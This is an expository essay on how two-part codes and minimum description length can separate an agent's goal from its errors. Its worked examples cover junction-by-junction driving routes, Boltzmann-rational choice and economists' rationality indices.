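# Two-part codes for behavior: separating a goal from deviations by description length

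## Basic concepts of behavior, goals and code length

A two-part code describes data in two pieces. The first states a model, and the second gives the additional information needed to recover the data exactly. Statisticians use such codes to choose between models. A crude model leaves a long second piece, while an elaborate one takes many bits to state, so they look for the model that minimizes the total length. Behavior can be described in the same way. Several months of mornings can be described briefly by "She wants to get to work early and mostly takes the quickest way", together with a list of the mornings when she did something else. The wish and the "mostly" make up the model, and the list is the residual. Counting the bits in each requires a few concepts from decision theory and coding theory.

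### Policies, reward functions and planners

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) provides the formal vocabulary. An agent is always in a state, which is a full description of its situation, and takes one action from a finite list. The environment then moves to a next state, possibly by chance. A policy π is a rule that gives the agent's action in every state. A reward function R assigns a number to each combination of state and action, and formally represents a goal.

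A commuter comes to the same fork every working morning. The left branch is the short way to her office, and the right branch is longer and passes a bakery. The state is the date, with its weekday and weather, and the two actions are left and right. Her policy covers every possible morning, including ones that never come, while her behavior is only a finite record of actions under that policy. Over 100 mornings, she went right on all 20 Fridays and on three other mornings with nothing obvious in common, and left on the remaining 77. One candidate for her reward function gives 1 to every left turn and 0 to every right turn, which represents wanting to be early.

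A reward function doesn't choose actions by itself. Armstrong and Mindermann use the term planner for a function p that takes a reward function and returns a policy. The planner contains all of the agent's rationality, as well as its limits and biases. A very simple planner picks the action with the highest immediate reward in each state. Given the commuter's reward for being early, it returns "always left". Another planner does the same from Monday to Thursday but turns right on Fridays out of habit. Because a planner has to work on any reward function, this one would send her past the bakery on Fridays whatever she wanted. A planner and a reward function that together yield a policy, p(R) = π, form a planner–reward pair.

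In Armstrong and Mindermann's setting, a planner returns one action per state. It could equally return a probability for each action, and coding theory shows why encoding behavior requires those probabilities.

### Why a code length is a negative log probability

A code assigns a string of 0s and 1s, called a codeword, to every object that someone might have to describe. The theory of description length uses prefix codes, in which no codeword is the beginning of another. Grünwald's *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle* gives an example in which a is 0, b is 10 and c is 11. A reader can split any message in this code into letters from left to right, without commas. If c were 01 instead, the code would no longer be a prefix code, because 01 begins with 0, and the message 010 could mean either "ab" or "ca".

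The prefix rule makes short codewords scarce. The codeword 0 takes up half of all possible messages, namely those that start with 0. A codeword of two bits takes up a quarter, and one of L bits takes up a share of 2^(−L). No message can start with two different codewords of a prefix code, so the shares never overlap and their sum cannot exceed 1:

Σ 2^(−L(x)) ≤ 1, summing over all objects x.

This is the Kraft inequality. It also holds in reverse, in that any set of lengths satisfying it belongs to some prefix code. The shares are therefore numbers between 0 and 1 that add up to at most 1, just as probabilities do. Writing P(x) for the share 2^(−L(x)) and solving for the length gives

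L(x) = −log₂ P(x).

An event of probability 1/8 takes 3 bits to encode, because 1/8 is 2^(−3). An event of probability 1/2 takes 1 bit, and a certain event takes none. Every probability distribution thus corresponds to a code, and every prefix code to a distribution. Grünwald calls this correspondence the most important observation of his tutorial. If the data follow a distribution P, no code has a shorter average length than the one corresponding to P.

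Code lengths need not be whole numbers. If a planner gives "left" a probability of 7/8, a left turn takes about 0.19 bits and a right turn takes 3 bits. A codeword for a single turn can't be 0.19 bits long, but encoding the whole record together requires rounding up only once, so the total is off by less than a bit.

This accounting is valid only if the designer of the code fixes it before seeing the data. Afterwards, one can always invent a code that writes the observed record as the single digit 1. Grünwald shows by counting that a code fixed in advance can shorten at most a fraction 2^(−k) of all sequences of a given length by more than k bits. A record of fair coin tosses therefore has less than one chance in a million of shrinking by more than 20 bits. A large saving is good evidence of some regularity, but it does not identify which one.

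### Kolmogorov complexity and its additive constant

A code built from probabilities depends on the choice of probabilities. Algorithmic information theory is meant to avoid that choice by allowing any computer program as a description. The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of a string x is the length of the shortest program, in a fixed general-purpose programming language, that prints x and then halts. For other objects, such as a planner or a reward function, it is the length of the shortest program that outputs a string describing the object.

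Three sequences of 10,000 binary digits show how much compressibility can vary. The block 0001 repeated 2,500 times has a very short program, a loop with a counter. A record of fair coin tosses almost certainly has no program much shorter than itself. The third sequence is irregular but has about four 0s to every 1, and it compresses to roughly 7,200 bits because the proportion is uneven. Its description divides naturally into the proportion, which takes a few bits, and the places of the 1s, which take nearly all the rest. Grünwald's terms for these two parts are structure and accidental information.

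K depends on the programming language, but only up to an additive constant. Grünwald and Vitányi (2008), in *Algorithmic Information Theory*, prove this with a compiler. Let p be the shortest Java program that prints x. There is a LISP program of some fixed length c that translates Java into LISP, and this translator followed by p is a LISP description of x. The shortest LISP description can only be as long or shorter, so

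K_LISP(x) ≤ K_Java(x) + c.

The same argument with the languages swapped gives the opposite bound. The complexities of a string x in any two general-purpose languages therefore differ by at most a constant C, which depends on the languages but not on x.

The constant C hardly matters for very long strings, but it can determine which of several short strings counts as simplest, and goals and planners may well be short. As Armstrong and Mindermann point out, C can be arbitrarily large, and nothing in the definition rules out a language in which one favored planner–reward pair has the one-digit program 0 while all others have enormous programs. That language is plainly contrived, but what makes a language reasonable is a long-standing open problem, and claims about the "simplest" account of an agent depend on the answer.

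Another drawback of K is that no program can compute it. If one could, a short program could search the whole numbers for the first with complexity at least m and print it. Stating m takes about 2 log₂ m bits, and the search adds a fixed number, so for large m this program would be much shorter than m bits. But the number it prints has, by definition, no program shorter than m bits, which is a contradiction. Ordinary compression software still gives upper bounds on K, and much of the practical theory uses restricted codes with computable lengths.

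### The minimum description length principle

The minimum description length principle, or MDL, turns code length into a rule of inference. In the words of Grünwald and Roos (2019), in *Minimum Description Length Revisited*, the best explanation of a data set "is provided by the shortest description of that data." In its two-part version, the rule is to choose the hypothesis H that minimizes

L(H) + L(D|H),

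where L(H) is the number of bits that state the hypothesis and L(D|H) the number that then recover the data D. If H assigns probabilities, the natural choice for the second term is −log₂ P(D|H).

The commuter's 100 mornings illustrate the trade-off. Recording them literally takes one bit per turn, or 100 bits. Under the hypothesis that she goes left with probability 7/8 every day, each of the 77 left turns takes 0.19 bits and each of the 23 right turns takes 3 bits, for a total of about 84 bits. If the hypothesis also says "except on Fridays, when she goes right with the same probability", it correctly predicts 97 mornings and misses 3, and the record takes about 28 bits. The Friday clause shortens the total description if it takes fewer than about 56 bits to state.

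No such natural choice exists for L(H). The same hypothesis can be long under one code and short under another, and Grünwald treats this as the weak point of the simple two-part method; later versions of MDL, among them the normalized maximum likelihood code, were built to remove it. The choice of a code for hypotheses is in effect the choice of a prior, meaning a distribution of probability over hypotheses before the data come in. Since lengths are negative logarithms, adding them multiplies probabilities:

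2^(−[L(H) + L(D|H)]) = 2^(−L(H)) × P(D|H).

By Bayes' rule, the right-hand side is proportional to the posterior probability of H given D, with prior 2^(−L(H)). The hypothesis with the shortest two-part description is therefore the most probable one given D, and each extra bit needed to state a hypothesis halves its prior probability.

Grünwald denies that MDL requires believing such a prior, or holding that simple hypotheses are more likely to be true. He presents MDL as a strategy for learning from limited data, which can be clever or stupid but not true or false. A standard theorem supports the strategy for prediction. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, state it for rules that fit the data exactly: if the shortest rule that fits n independent observations has length L, then with probability at least 1 − δ its error rate on new observations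 from the same source is at most (L ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/n. They add that two rules can both have this guarantee and still disagree in circumstances that the source never produced. For example, a short description of the commuter's habits is a good guide to her next hundred ordinary mornings, but a poorer guide to what she would do if the bakery closed.

### Origins, and Dennett's use of compression

Two-part coding has more than one origin. In 1968 Wallace and Boulton published a method for sorting items into classes. It grew into the minimum message length principle, in which a message first states a model and then uses it to encode the data. Wallace developed his ideas without knowing of Kolmogorov complexity, which Solomonoff, Kolmogorov and Chaitin had introduced independently in the 1960s. In the early 1970s Kolmogorov proposed encoding an individual string in two parts, one structural and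 one random, an idea that his structure function makes exact. Rissanen introduced MDL in 1978, in *Modeling by the Shortest Data Description*. He took inspiration from Kolmogorov's 1965 paper on complexity and from Akaike's criterion for choosing statistical models. He had come across Wallace's work by then, but Grünwald judges that he developed his ideas mostly independently of it.

In philosophy, Dennett (1991) argues in *Real Patterns* that a pattern in data is real if some description of the data is shorter than listing it bit by bit, whether or not anyone has found that description. His example is a frame of 900 printed dots, in alternating blocks of ten black and ten white, with some dots changed by random noise. Sending the frame dot by dot takes 900 bits. Describing the stripes and then listing the exceptions takes far fewer bits if there are few exceptions, but saves nothing if there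 are too many.

Dennett applies the same test to belief and desire. Treating a person, or a chess-playing machine, as wanting things and acting on beliefs lets us predict what they do with a tiny fraction of the calculation needed to trace the physics, so he counts the pattern of wants and beliefs as real too. This argument is looser than the one about frames of dots, where he compares numbers of bits. For agents he points mainly to the calculation saved, and he writes no code for anybody's desires. He also accepts the uncomfortable consequence that two interpreters may both predict a person well in the long run, yet attribute different beliefs and desires to her and disagree about which of her acts are pattern and which are noise, with no deeper fact to settle it.

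### Two cuts

An account of a goal has to draw two boundaries. The first, between pattern and noise, separates the model, which contains both the goal and the planner, from the residual. In the commuter's record, the three stray right turns fall into the residual, and dropping the Friday clause from the model would add twenty more. Total code length bears directly on where to draw this boundary, because each regularity moved into the model lengthens the model and shortens the residual.

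The second cut divides the model itself into a goal and a planner, and the Friday detour can belong to either. Perhaps the commuter wants only to be early, and her planner has a Friday habit. Or perhaps she likes to pass the bakery on Fridays, so her reward function gives the right turn a higher value on those days and her planner simply takes the best action. Both pairs of planner and reward function produce the same policy, so they predict the same 97 mornings, miss the same three, and leave identical residuals. Even a longer record of her turns at the fork could not distinguish them. Their code lengths can differ only in the bits needed to state the planner and the reward function. The difference between them still matters to a friend who is thinking of reminding her on Friday to turn left, because the reminder would help only if the detour is a habit.

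Either cut can occur without the other. A curve fitted to a set of measurements, with a list of deviations, has a model and a residual but nothing that corresponds to a goal. Armstrong and Mindermann take the opposite case. They assume an observer who already knows the agent's whole policy, and they allow only pairs of a planner and a reward function that reproduce it exactly. The three stray mornings would then have to go into the planner or the reward function. This leaves no residual, so the whole difficulty lies in the second cut, between planner and reward function, where the simplest pairs include degenerate ones that put the entire policy in one of the two.

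## Encoding behavior as a goal, a rationality model and a list of errors

A record of real behavior usually contains some choices that no plausible goal predicts. A complete description of it therefore needs a reward function R, a planner p, and enough extra information to recover the actions that R and p leave open. Its length is

total = L(R) + L(p) + L(actions given R and p).

The first two terms add up to the length of the model, and the last is the length of the residual. Armstrong and Mindermann's setting has no residual, and they measure the planner and the reward function jointly, as K(p, R). Their measure counts any information the two share once, while the sum above counts it twice.

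### What the terms contain

An arbitrary reward function, written out as a number for every state and action, usually takes more bits than the behavior it is supposed to explain. L(R) is small only if the code restricts rewards to a simple form. If every permitted reward function gives 1 for arriving at some destination and 0 for everything else, the sender only has to name the destination. The destination still determines the best action at every point on the map, including points the agent never reaches.

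L(p) is the description length of a program, such as a search for the shortest route, that turns any permitted reward function into a policy. This length includes the program's settings, such as how often the agent fails to follow the route the search finds.

The last term is −log₂ of the probability that the planner, given R, assigns to the recorded actions. Errors usually account for most of it, but choices between equally good actions need bits too. If two exits are equally close, recording which one the agent took needs one bit, though neither is a mistake. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) gives a formula that includes such ties.

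Sender and receiver agree on everything else in advance: the model of the environment, the list of possible actions and the language of the message. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) defines a two-part code in the same way, with both sides knowing the inputs and the sender transmitting only the labels. In a code for behavior, the inputs are the agent's states and the labels are its actions. A receiver with a map can decode one turn, look up where it leads, and then decode the next.

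The map doesn't count toward description length because every description under comparison uses it. But the map is the observer's, so an agent that heads for a bridge without knowing that it is closed makes an error by this count, even if its choice was sensible given what it believed. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) cites a proof that differences between an agent's internal model of the world and its real environment limit which goals an observer can infer from behavior. The study therefore also assesses its agents' behavior against their internal beliefs.

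### One hundred junctions

Suppose a driver heading for one of 128 possible destinations passes 100 junctions with four exits each. For each destination, exactly one exit at each junction begins the shortest route from that junction. Listing her choices one by one takes 2 bits per junction, or 200 bits.

Now suppose that one destination, the airport, predicts 90 of her 100 choices. A sender can use this destination to describe all 100 choices as follows.

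1. Name the destination. There are 128 = 2⁷ candidates, so this takes 7 bits.
2. State the number of errors. It can be anything from 0 to 100, and log₂ 101 is about 6.7 bits.
3. State where the 10 errors occurred. There are about 17.3 trillion ways to choose 10 junctions out of 100, and picking out one of them takes 44.0 bits.
4. State which wrong exit she took each time. There are three wrong exits at each junction, so this takes 10 × log₂ 3, or 15.8 bits.

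The sum is about 73.5 bits, plus the fixed length of the planner program. To decode the message, the receiver runs the planner on the map with the airport as the goal, follows the shortest route from junction to junction, and substitutes the listed exit wherever the message marks an error. After each error, the planner finds the shortest route from the new position, so one wrong turn does not make the later predictions wrong.

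With k errors in place of 10, the length without the planner program is

7 + log₂ 101 + log₂ C(100, k) + k log₂ 3,

where C(100, k) is the number of ways to choose k junctions out of 100.

The 6.7 bits for the number of errors could count as part of the model or part of the residual. Grünwald and Vitányi discuss a similar case, in which a series of coin tosses is described by giving the number of 1s and then identifying the sequence among all those with that many 1s. They assign the number of 1s to the model because it plays the role of the coin's bias. By the same reasoning, the number of errors belongs to L(p) because it measures how reliable the driver is. That puts 7 bits in L(R), 6.7 bits plus the length of the program in L(p), and 59.8 bits in the residual.

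Orseau and colleagues arrive at the same figures from probabilities. Their agent takes a best action with probability 1 − ε and otherwise picks evenly among the rest. An observer who doesn't know ε can average over all its values from 0 to 1, giving each the same weight. For 90 correct choices and 10 errors, the average is

∫ (1 − ε)⁹⁰ ε¹⁰ dε = 1 / (101 × C(100, 10)).

The negative logarithm of the right-hand side is 6.7 + 44.0 bits, and choosing uniformly among three wrong exits for each error adds the other 15.8. Stating the number of errors and then their positions therefore takes exactly as many bits as treating every error rate as equally likely beforehand. A Boltzmann-rational planner would give different lengths, because it makes an error less often when the error loses more value.

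Orseau and colleagues instead add up the probabilities of the record under all the candidate goals. This makes the code slightly shorter than one that specifies a single goal, because the other 127 destinations also contribute some probability. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* likewise describes two-part codes as generally suboptimal. In the driver's case, the two-part code is only slightly longer unless another destination fits nearly as well as the airport, and it has the advantage of identifying one goal.

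### When the goal stops paying for itself

A literal listing uses 2 bits per choice. A correct prediction saves almost all of them, but an error takes more than 2 bits to encode because the message must include its position. Going from 10 errors to 11 adds 4.6 bits. The table gives the length for different numbers of errors, and the longest planner program that keeps the total within 200 bits.

| Errors in 100 choices | Length without planner program (bits) | Room for planner program (bits) |
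|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.7 | 186.3 |
| 10 | 73.5 | 126.5 |
| 20 | 114.2 | 85.8 |
| 30 | 145.8 | 54.2 |
| 40 | 170.5 | 29.5 |
| 50 | 189.3 | 10.7 |
| 57 | 198.9 | 1.1 |
| 58 | 200.1 | none |
| 75 | 210.2 | none |

Even if the planner takes no bits to describe, stating the goal no longer shortens the description once the driver makes 58 errors. She still takes the right exit 42 times, where random choice would give about 25, so her turns are probably related to the airport. But this regularity saves too few bits to offset the bits needed to state it. A driver who picked exits at random would make about 75 errors, and describing her by a destination would take about 10 bits more than listing her turns.

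Beyond 75 errors, the description length falls again. Describing a driver who took the wrong exit at all 100 junctions would take only 172.2 bits. Systematically avoiding the route to the airport is also a regularity, and the number of errors is enough to convey it. Any strong dependence of her choices on the destination shortens the message, whether she drives toward it or away from it.

Counting the bits needed for the planner program lowers the number of errors at which stating the goal still shortens the code. The limit is at most 31 errors if the planner takes 50 bits, and 16 if it takes 100. A real planner could easily take more. A route-finding routine of 375 characters, at 8 bits per character, takes 3,000 bits, which is more than stating the goal could save on any record of 100 four-way choices.

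A longer record could offset the program's 3,000 bits. If the driver keeps making errors at one junction in ten, describing her by her destination takes about 0.63 bits per junction instead of 2, which saves 3,000 bits after roughly 2,200 junctions. The same program can also describe many drivers, since only the destination and the errors differ between them.

Another option is to build the planner into the language that sender and receiver share, so that it adds nothing to the message's length. This changes every total by a fixed amount, much as a change of programming language does, but for a single drive that amount determines whether mentioning the airport shortens the message. Orseau and colleagues compare goal-directed descriptions with mechanical ones, and in one version of their theory they also penalize mechanical descriptions for computing time. They warn that if only agents escape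 a penalty for working out the best action, everything may come to look like an agent. They suggest counting the goal's length twice to compensate.

### What a saving shows

If the planner is fixed in advance, a saving of 126.5 bits practically rules out chance. A driver who picked exits at random would have less than one chance in 10³⁷ of producing a record that compresses this much, by the counting argument for codes. The 7 bits for the destination already account for the observer trying 128 candidates and keeping the best. If the observer also chose the planner after seeing the record, the planner's length must be subtracted from the saving before this argument applies.

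The goal "going to the airport" captures much of the regularity in the driver's turns, but there may be a shorter way to describe it. She may be following blue signs that happen to lead to the airport, and the rule "take the exit with the blue sign" might predict the same 90 turns without any route search. The ten errors may also follow a rule, in which case listing them one by one makes the description longer than necessary.

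Orseau and colleagues compared descriptions with and without goals directly. They moved a triangle around a small grid with walls and four colored balloons. One description treated it as a "device", whose next move depends only on its last move and on what is in front of it. The other treated it as an agent heading for one of the balloons with some rate of error. Converted into bits, their results for five paths are:

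| Path | As a device | As an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Straight to a balloon | 26.2 | 16.3 |
| To a balloon by a poor route | 120.5 | 103.9 |
| Along the walls | 29.0 | 65.7 |
| In circles, 25 steps | 26.0 | 54.1 |
| Random, 100 steps | 204.3 | 207.9 |

The poor route took 66 steps when 36 would have been enough, but the goal still gave the shorter description. The goal gave a much longer description for the triangle that turned whenever it met a wall, though an onlooker might say that the triangle wanted to avoid walls. For the circular path, the agent description is longer than a literal listing, which would take 50 bits. Both descriptions of the random path are also longer than a literal listing, which would take 200 bits.

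These comparisons depend on which goals the code allows. In another run, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned toward a different one. Describing it as an agent with a single fixed goal took 132.9 bits, and describing it as a device took 93.0. Allowing the goal to change along the way reduced the agent description to 43.7 bits. An observer who had tried only fixed goals would have concluded that the triangle had no goal.

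The saving from using a goal also can't prove that no shorter description without a goal exists. A planner program together with a destination is a program that maps situations to actions, so in a general-purpose language every goal-based description is also a mechanical one. A goal-based description can therefore be shorter than the shortest mechanical one only if the planner's length isn't counted, and then by at most that length.

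A saving in description length also does not show how the agent works inside. Orseau and colleagues give the example of the policy network in AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game go. The network plays at a high level without looking ahead. A mechanical description of it is a huge list of seemingly arbitrary numbers, while "it wants to win at go" is very short, yet the network only reacts to the position on the board. Dennett makes a similar point about people. He argues that the rules an observer finds in someone's thinking need be no more explicitly represented in her than the principles of aerodynamics are in a bird's wing. He contrasts this with the philosopher Jerry Fodor's view that beliefs are real only if the pattern also exists as structures in the brain, with errors of performance and observation added to it.

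*The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) is closer to Fodor's side. It defines having a goal as having a mental state that directs behavior toward whatever is likely to achieve the goal. Such goals can combine with one another and with knowledge. For example, a runner training for the Boston marathon who also wants to avoid injury still goes on practice runs, but lengthens them only gradually. This is a claim about how behavior would change if the goal or the knowledge changed. The driver's 100 turns provide little evidence for or against it, because she had the same goal and the same map throughout.

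*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) finds problems with tests of both behavior and internal mechanism, and concludes that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively. That conclusion holds for the driver in a limited sense. Anyone who accepts the map, the 128 destinations and the code will calculate the same 73.5 bits, but another observer may reasonably start from a different code. Orseau and colleagues acknowledge this, and describe the probability they assign to a system being an agent as subjective.

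### Describing outcomes instead of behavior

*Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization*, a 2021 post by John Wentworth (johnswentworth) on the forum LessWrong, connects goals with description length in a different way. It shows that maximizing expected utility is equivalent to minimizing the expected number of bits needed to describe the state of the world, in a code that depends on the utility function. The utility function assigns a number to each state of the world, with higher numbers for better states.

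*Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization* uses building a house as its example. Suppose a code assigns probability 1/2 to a finished house on the site and 1/1,024 to a particular pile of lumber. Describing the site takes 10 bits when it holds that pile of lumber and 1 bit when the house is finished. The builders shorten the description by changing the world while the code stays the same.

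The general argument takes a few lines. Let u(X) be the utility of the world state X, and define a probability distribution M₂ by

P(X | M₂) = 2^u(X) / Z,

where Z is the sum of 2^u(X) over all states, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. The code length of X is then −log₂ P(X | M₂) = log₂ Z − u(X). Since log₂ Z is a constant, each extra unit of utility makes the description one bit shorter, and whatever choice maximizes expected utility also minimizes expected length. The argument works in reverse too, because any distribution M₂ defines a utility function u(X) = log₂ P(X | M₂).

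If M₁ is the distribution of outcomes that the agent's choices produce, the expected length is the entropy of M₁ plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence of M₁ from M₂. The entropy measures how unpredictable the outcomes are. The divergence is the average number of extra bits needed because the code is designed for M₂ but the outcomes follow M₁. Wentworth therefore interprets a utility maximizer as trying to make the world look like a particular model.

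Commenters on the post raised two difficulties. Daniel Kokotajlo asked about utilities without an upper limit, such as the number of paperclips in the world, since a code length cannot fall below zero. Wentworth replied that the normalizing constant Z is then infinite, but one can leave the distribution unnormalized and use only the differences in length between states. localdeity imagined a world of 100 bits in which an agent dislikes a random quarter of the states and likes the rest equally. Specifying one of the liked states still takes 99.58 bits, so even complete success barely narrows down the state of the world. The equivalence still holds here, but the example undermines the intuition that optimizing the world always means compressing it substantially.

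Wentworth's code describes what happens in the world, whereas the three-term sum describes what the agent does. A driver who makes ten wrong turns on the way to the airport ends up in the same place as one who makes none, so a code for final locations gives both the same length, but recording their turns takes 73.5 bits for the first driver and 13.7 for the second. If a driver's car breaks down a mile short of the airport, her turns take as many bits to describe as before, but her final location takes more. A passenger who sleeps all the way there has an outcome with the same short description as a driver's, even though he made no choices.

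Wentworth's result also takes the goal, M₂, as given, so the expected length does not include the bits needed to state it. The equivalence holds whether the utility function takes seven bits to write down or a billion.

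## How the choice of error code moves the line between goal and noise

The driver's 73.5-bit message used the same number of bits for every wrong exit, whether it delayed her by ten seconds or half an hour. Other codes use more bits for serious errors than for minor ones. The choice of code affects which goal gives the shortest description, which deviations get their own rule, and which remain in the residual as noise.

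### Exception lists and the Houtman–Maks index

If every error takes the same number of bits to describe, and so does every candidate goal, the best goal is the one that leaves the fewest errors. Economists use the same criterion to measure how far people are from choosing consistently. Houtman and Maks (1985), in *Determining All Maximal Data Subsets Consistent with Revealed Preference*, start from a record of what a consumer bought in each period and at what prices. If she bought one bundle of goods when she could have afforded another, they infer that she prefers the first. No utility function fits these preferences if they form a cycle, with bundle 1 preferred to bundle 2, 2 to 3, and 3 to 1. The Houtman–Maks index is the smallest number of purchases one has to drop so that some utility function fits the rest.

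There can be several smallest sets. Dropping any one of the three purchases breaks the circle, so any of them could be treated as the mistake. Houtman and Maks's algorithm therefore lists all the smallest sets.

The index allows any utility function and does not count the bits needed to state it. This works for consumers because the bundles they can afford overlap from one period to the next, so their choices can contradict each other. The driver passes each junction only once, so an unrestricted reward function could give the highest reward to whichever exit she took, and the index would be zero for any drive. Her wrong turns count as errors only because the code restricts her goal to 128 destinations.

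### Boltzmann-rational codes

A Boltzmann-rational planner takes action a in state s with probability

P(a|s) = exp(βQ(s,a)) / Σ exp(βQ(s,b)), summing over all available actions b.

Q(s,a) is the value of the action, meaning its immediate reward plus whatever the agent can expect afterwards. The code length of the action is the negative logarithm of this probability:

−log₂ P(a|s) = log₂ Σ exp(βQ(s,b)) − βQ(s,a)/ln 2.

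The sum is the same for every action in the state, so an action worth d less than the best one takes βd/ln 2 (about 1.44βd) more bits to encode.

Suppose the four exits at a junction add 0, 1, 2 and 10 minutes to the driver's trip, and β is 1 per minute. The table compares the Boltzmann code with an exception code that also gives the best exit a probability of about two-thirds but divides the rest equally among the other three.

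| Minutes lost | Exception code (bits) | Boltzmann code (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| 1 | 3.16 | 2.03 |
| 2 | 3.16 | 3.47 |
| 10 | 3.16 | 15.02 |

The two codes can favor different goals. On a drive past many such junctions, the same route might contain six errors of one minute each if the driver is going to the airport, but a single error of ten minutes if she is going to the harbor. The exception code is shorter for the harbor because that goal leaves one error instead of six. The Boltzmann code is shorter for the airport because the six one-minute errors add 8.7 bits in total, while the ten-minute error adds 14.4.

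### Why the probabilities are exponential

The best-known justification for the exponential form comes from inverse reinforcement learning, the problem of inferring a reward function from behavior. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe a route by a list of features f, such as the miles of each type of road and the number of left turns, and assume that its reward is a weighted sum θ·f. They require the model's routes to have the same features, on average, as the observed ones. Requiring the observed routes to be optimal would not determine the weights, because every route is optimal when all the weights are zero.

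Many probability distributions over routes meet this requirement. Ziebart and colleagues choose the one with the highest entropy, on the ground that any other would express a preference among routes that the features do not imply. Maximizing −Σ P ln P under the constraint makes ln P equal to θ·f plus a constant, and so

P(route) = exp(θ·f)/Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. This is a Boltzmann rule whose options are whole routes, with β absorbed into the weights.

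Under the maximum-entropy distribution, a route takes log₂ Z − θ·f/ln 2 bits to encode, so the average length depends only on the average features and is the same for every source of routes with those averages. One such source is the maximum-entropy distribution itself, and no code has a shorter average length for that source. An observer who knows only the average features therefore cannot find a code that guarantees a shorter average length.

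Other arguments lead to the same formula. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) models a person who settles for an expected reward below the maximum. The highest-entropy distribution with that expected reward is again Boltzmann, and β falls as the shortfall grows. In *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, Pitis (2026) assumes that the ratio between the probabilities of two actions is a function ψ of only the difference in their values. For any three actions a, b and c, the probability ratio of a to b times that of b to c must equal that of a to c. Therefore ψ(d₁)ψ(d₂) = ψ(d₁ + d₂), and the only increasing functions with this property are exponentials.

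An exception code violates Pitis's assumption. With a 10 percent error rate and only two exits open, the driver takes the better exit nine times as often as the worse one. If a third exit opens that is better than both, taking either of the original two becomes an error. The code gives both errors the same probability, so the ratio between them falls from 9:1 to 1:1.

Pitis offers the assumption as a standard for designing agents and does not claim that people satisfy it. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) points out that Boltzmann rationality is not the only plausible model of noisy choice. Random-utility models add a random disturbance to the value of each option and assume that the person picks the option with the highest resulting value. Different assumptions about the disturbance give different code lengths for the same error.

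### Measuring errors by money or by rank

Economists have also proposed indices that account for the size of an error. Afriat's efficiency index, from the early 1970s, measures it in money. All of a consumer's budgets are shrunk by the same proportion until the options she passed up no longer contradict her choices. The smaller the necessary cut, the more efficient she is. *A Measure of Rationality and Welfare* (Apesteguia and Ballester, 2015) proposes a swaps index, which uses rank instead. Given a preference ordering, it counts the available options ranked above the one the person took, and adds up these counts across all her choices. The index is the lowest total for any ordering.

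The indices can lead to different conclusions about what someone wants. For example, a man with $20 to spend eats at the same café eleven times. On eight days the menu offers fish at $16, pasta at $19 and salad at $12, and he takes the fish five times and the pasta three times. On the other three days the fish has run out, and he takes the salad twice and the pasta once. No ranking of the dishes fits all eleven choices. The table gives the errors under three rankings, using Apesteguia and Ballester's version of Afriat's index for menus.

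| Ranking, best first | Choices to drop (Houtman–Maks) | Better dishes passed over (swaps) | Budget cut needed (Afriat) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fish, salad, pasta | **4** | 7 | 40% |
| Fish, pasta, salad | 5 | **5** | 20% |
| Pasta, fish, salad | 7 | 7 | **5%** |

Each index is lowest for a different ranking, and the other three possible rankings are not best on any index. The Houtman–Maks index is lowest with salad above pasta. When fish is ranked first, only the days without fish can separate salad from pasta, and on those days he took salad twice and pasta once. The swaps index also counts the three days when he took pasta although both fish and salad were available. Over all the menus, he chose pasta four times and salad twice.

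Afriat's index ranks the pasta first, although he passed it over seven times. Pasta is so expensive that cutting his budget by just over 5 percent would put it out of reach, and the index counts only the largest necessary cut, however often the error recurs. Apesteguia and Ballester object that the monetary size of an error need not match its importance to the person. They prove that their own index finds the true ordering whenever, for any two options, the person chooses the better one more often than the worse one from menus that contain both. This condition holds in random-utility models, among others. It can fail when people overlook some of the options, because a person rarely chooses a good option that he rarely notices.

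The swaps index corresponds to a simple code. Suppose the man goes down his ranking of the available dishes and passes over each one with probability μ. He then chooses a dish ranked below k others with probability (1 − μ)μᵏ, or μᵏ if it is the last on the menu. Except when he chooses the last dish, each better dish he passes over adds log₂(1/μ) bits, or 3.3 bits if μ is 0.1. A code for separate choices cannot reproduce Afriat's index in this way. Code lengths add up across choices, so making the same error seven times takes seven times as many extra bits, while Afriat's index stays the same.

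In real data, some pairs of indices disagree much more than others. Apesteguia and Ballester reanalyzed an experiment in which 128 participants aged 7, 11 or 21 each chose from eleven menus of two goods. Among the 58 who chose inconsistently, the rank correlation of the swaps index was 0.97 with the Houtman–Maks index but only 0.51 with Afriat's. Even the swaps and Houtman–Maks indices ranked some participants differently. Making one participant consistent required dropping two choices, compared with three for another, but the first participant's errors amounted to five swaps and the second's to only three.

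The swaps index also misses some inconsistent choices. *Measuring Stochastic Rationality* (2023) finds that the index is largely insensitive to violations of transitivity in choice probabilities, for example when someone usually takes a over b, b over c, and c over a. The paper concludes that the index is best suited to deterministic choice procedures.

### When an exception joins the model

With an error rate of 10 percent and three wrong exits, an error takes log₂ 30, or 4.91 bits, and a correct choice takes 0.15 bits. Suppose the driver always takes the left exit at junctions with a gas station, even when another exit is quicker. Adding a rule for this to the model turns each such error into a correct prediction and saves about 4.8 bits. A rule that takes 20 bits to state therefore shortens the total description after five occurrences, which save 23.8 bits, but not after four, which save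 19.0.

With error rate ε and m wrong options, a rule of L bits that covers n errors shortens the message if

n × log₂(m(1 − ε)/ε) > L.

The rule misfires when it predicts a left at a gas station but she takes the quickest exit. That turn becomes an error and adds the same 4.8 bits, so the rule must cover at least five more errors than it has misfires. Like the 7 bits for the destination, the 20 bits also allow for the number of candidates the observer could have tried, here about a million rules.

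A rule must cover five errors to be worth adding if the error rate stays fixed, but only four if the observer re-estimates the rate afterward. With 10 errors in 100 choices, a rule that covers four leaves six, and re-estimating the error rate at 6 percent then shortens the encoded record by 20.5 bits in all. Each remaining error now takes 5.6 bits to encode instead of 4.9, so adding one rule makes it easier for the next to qualify.

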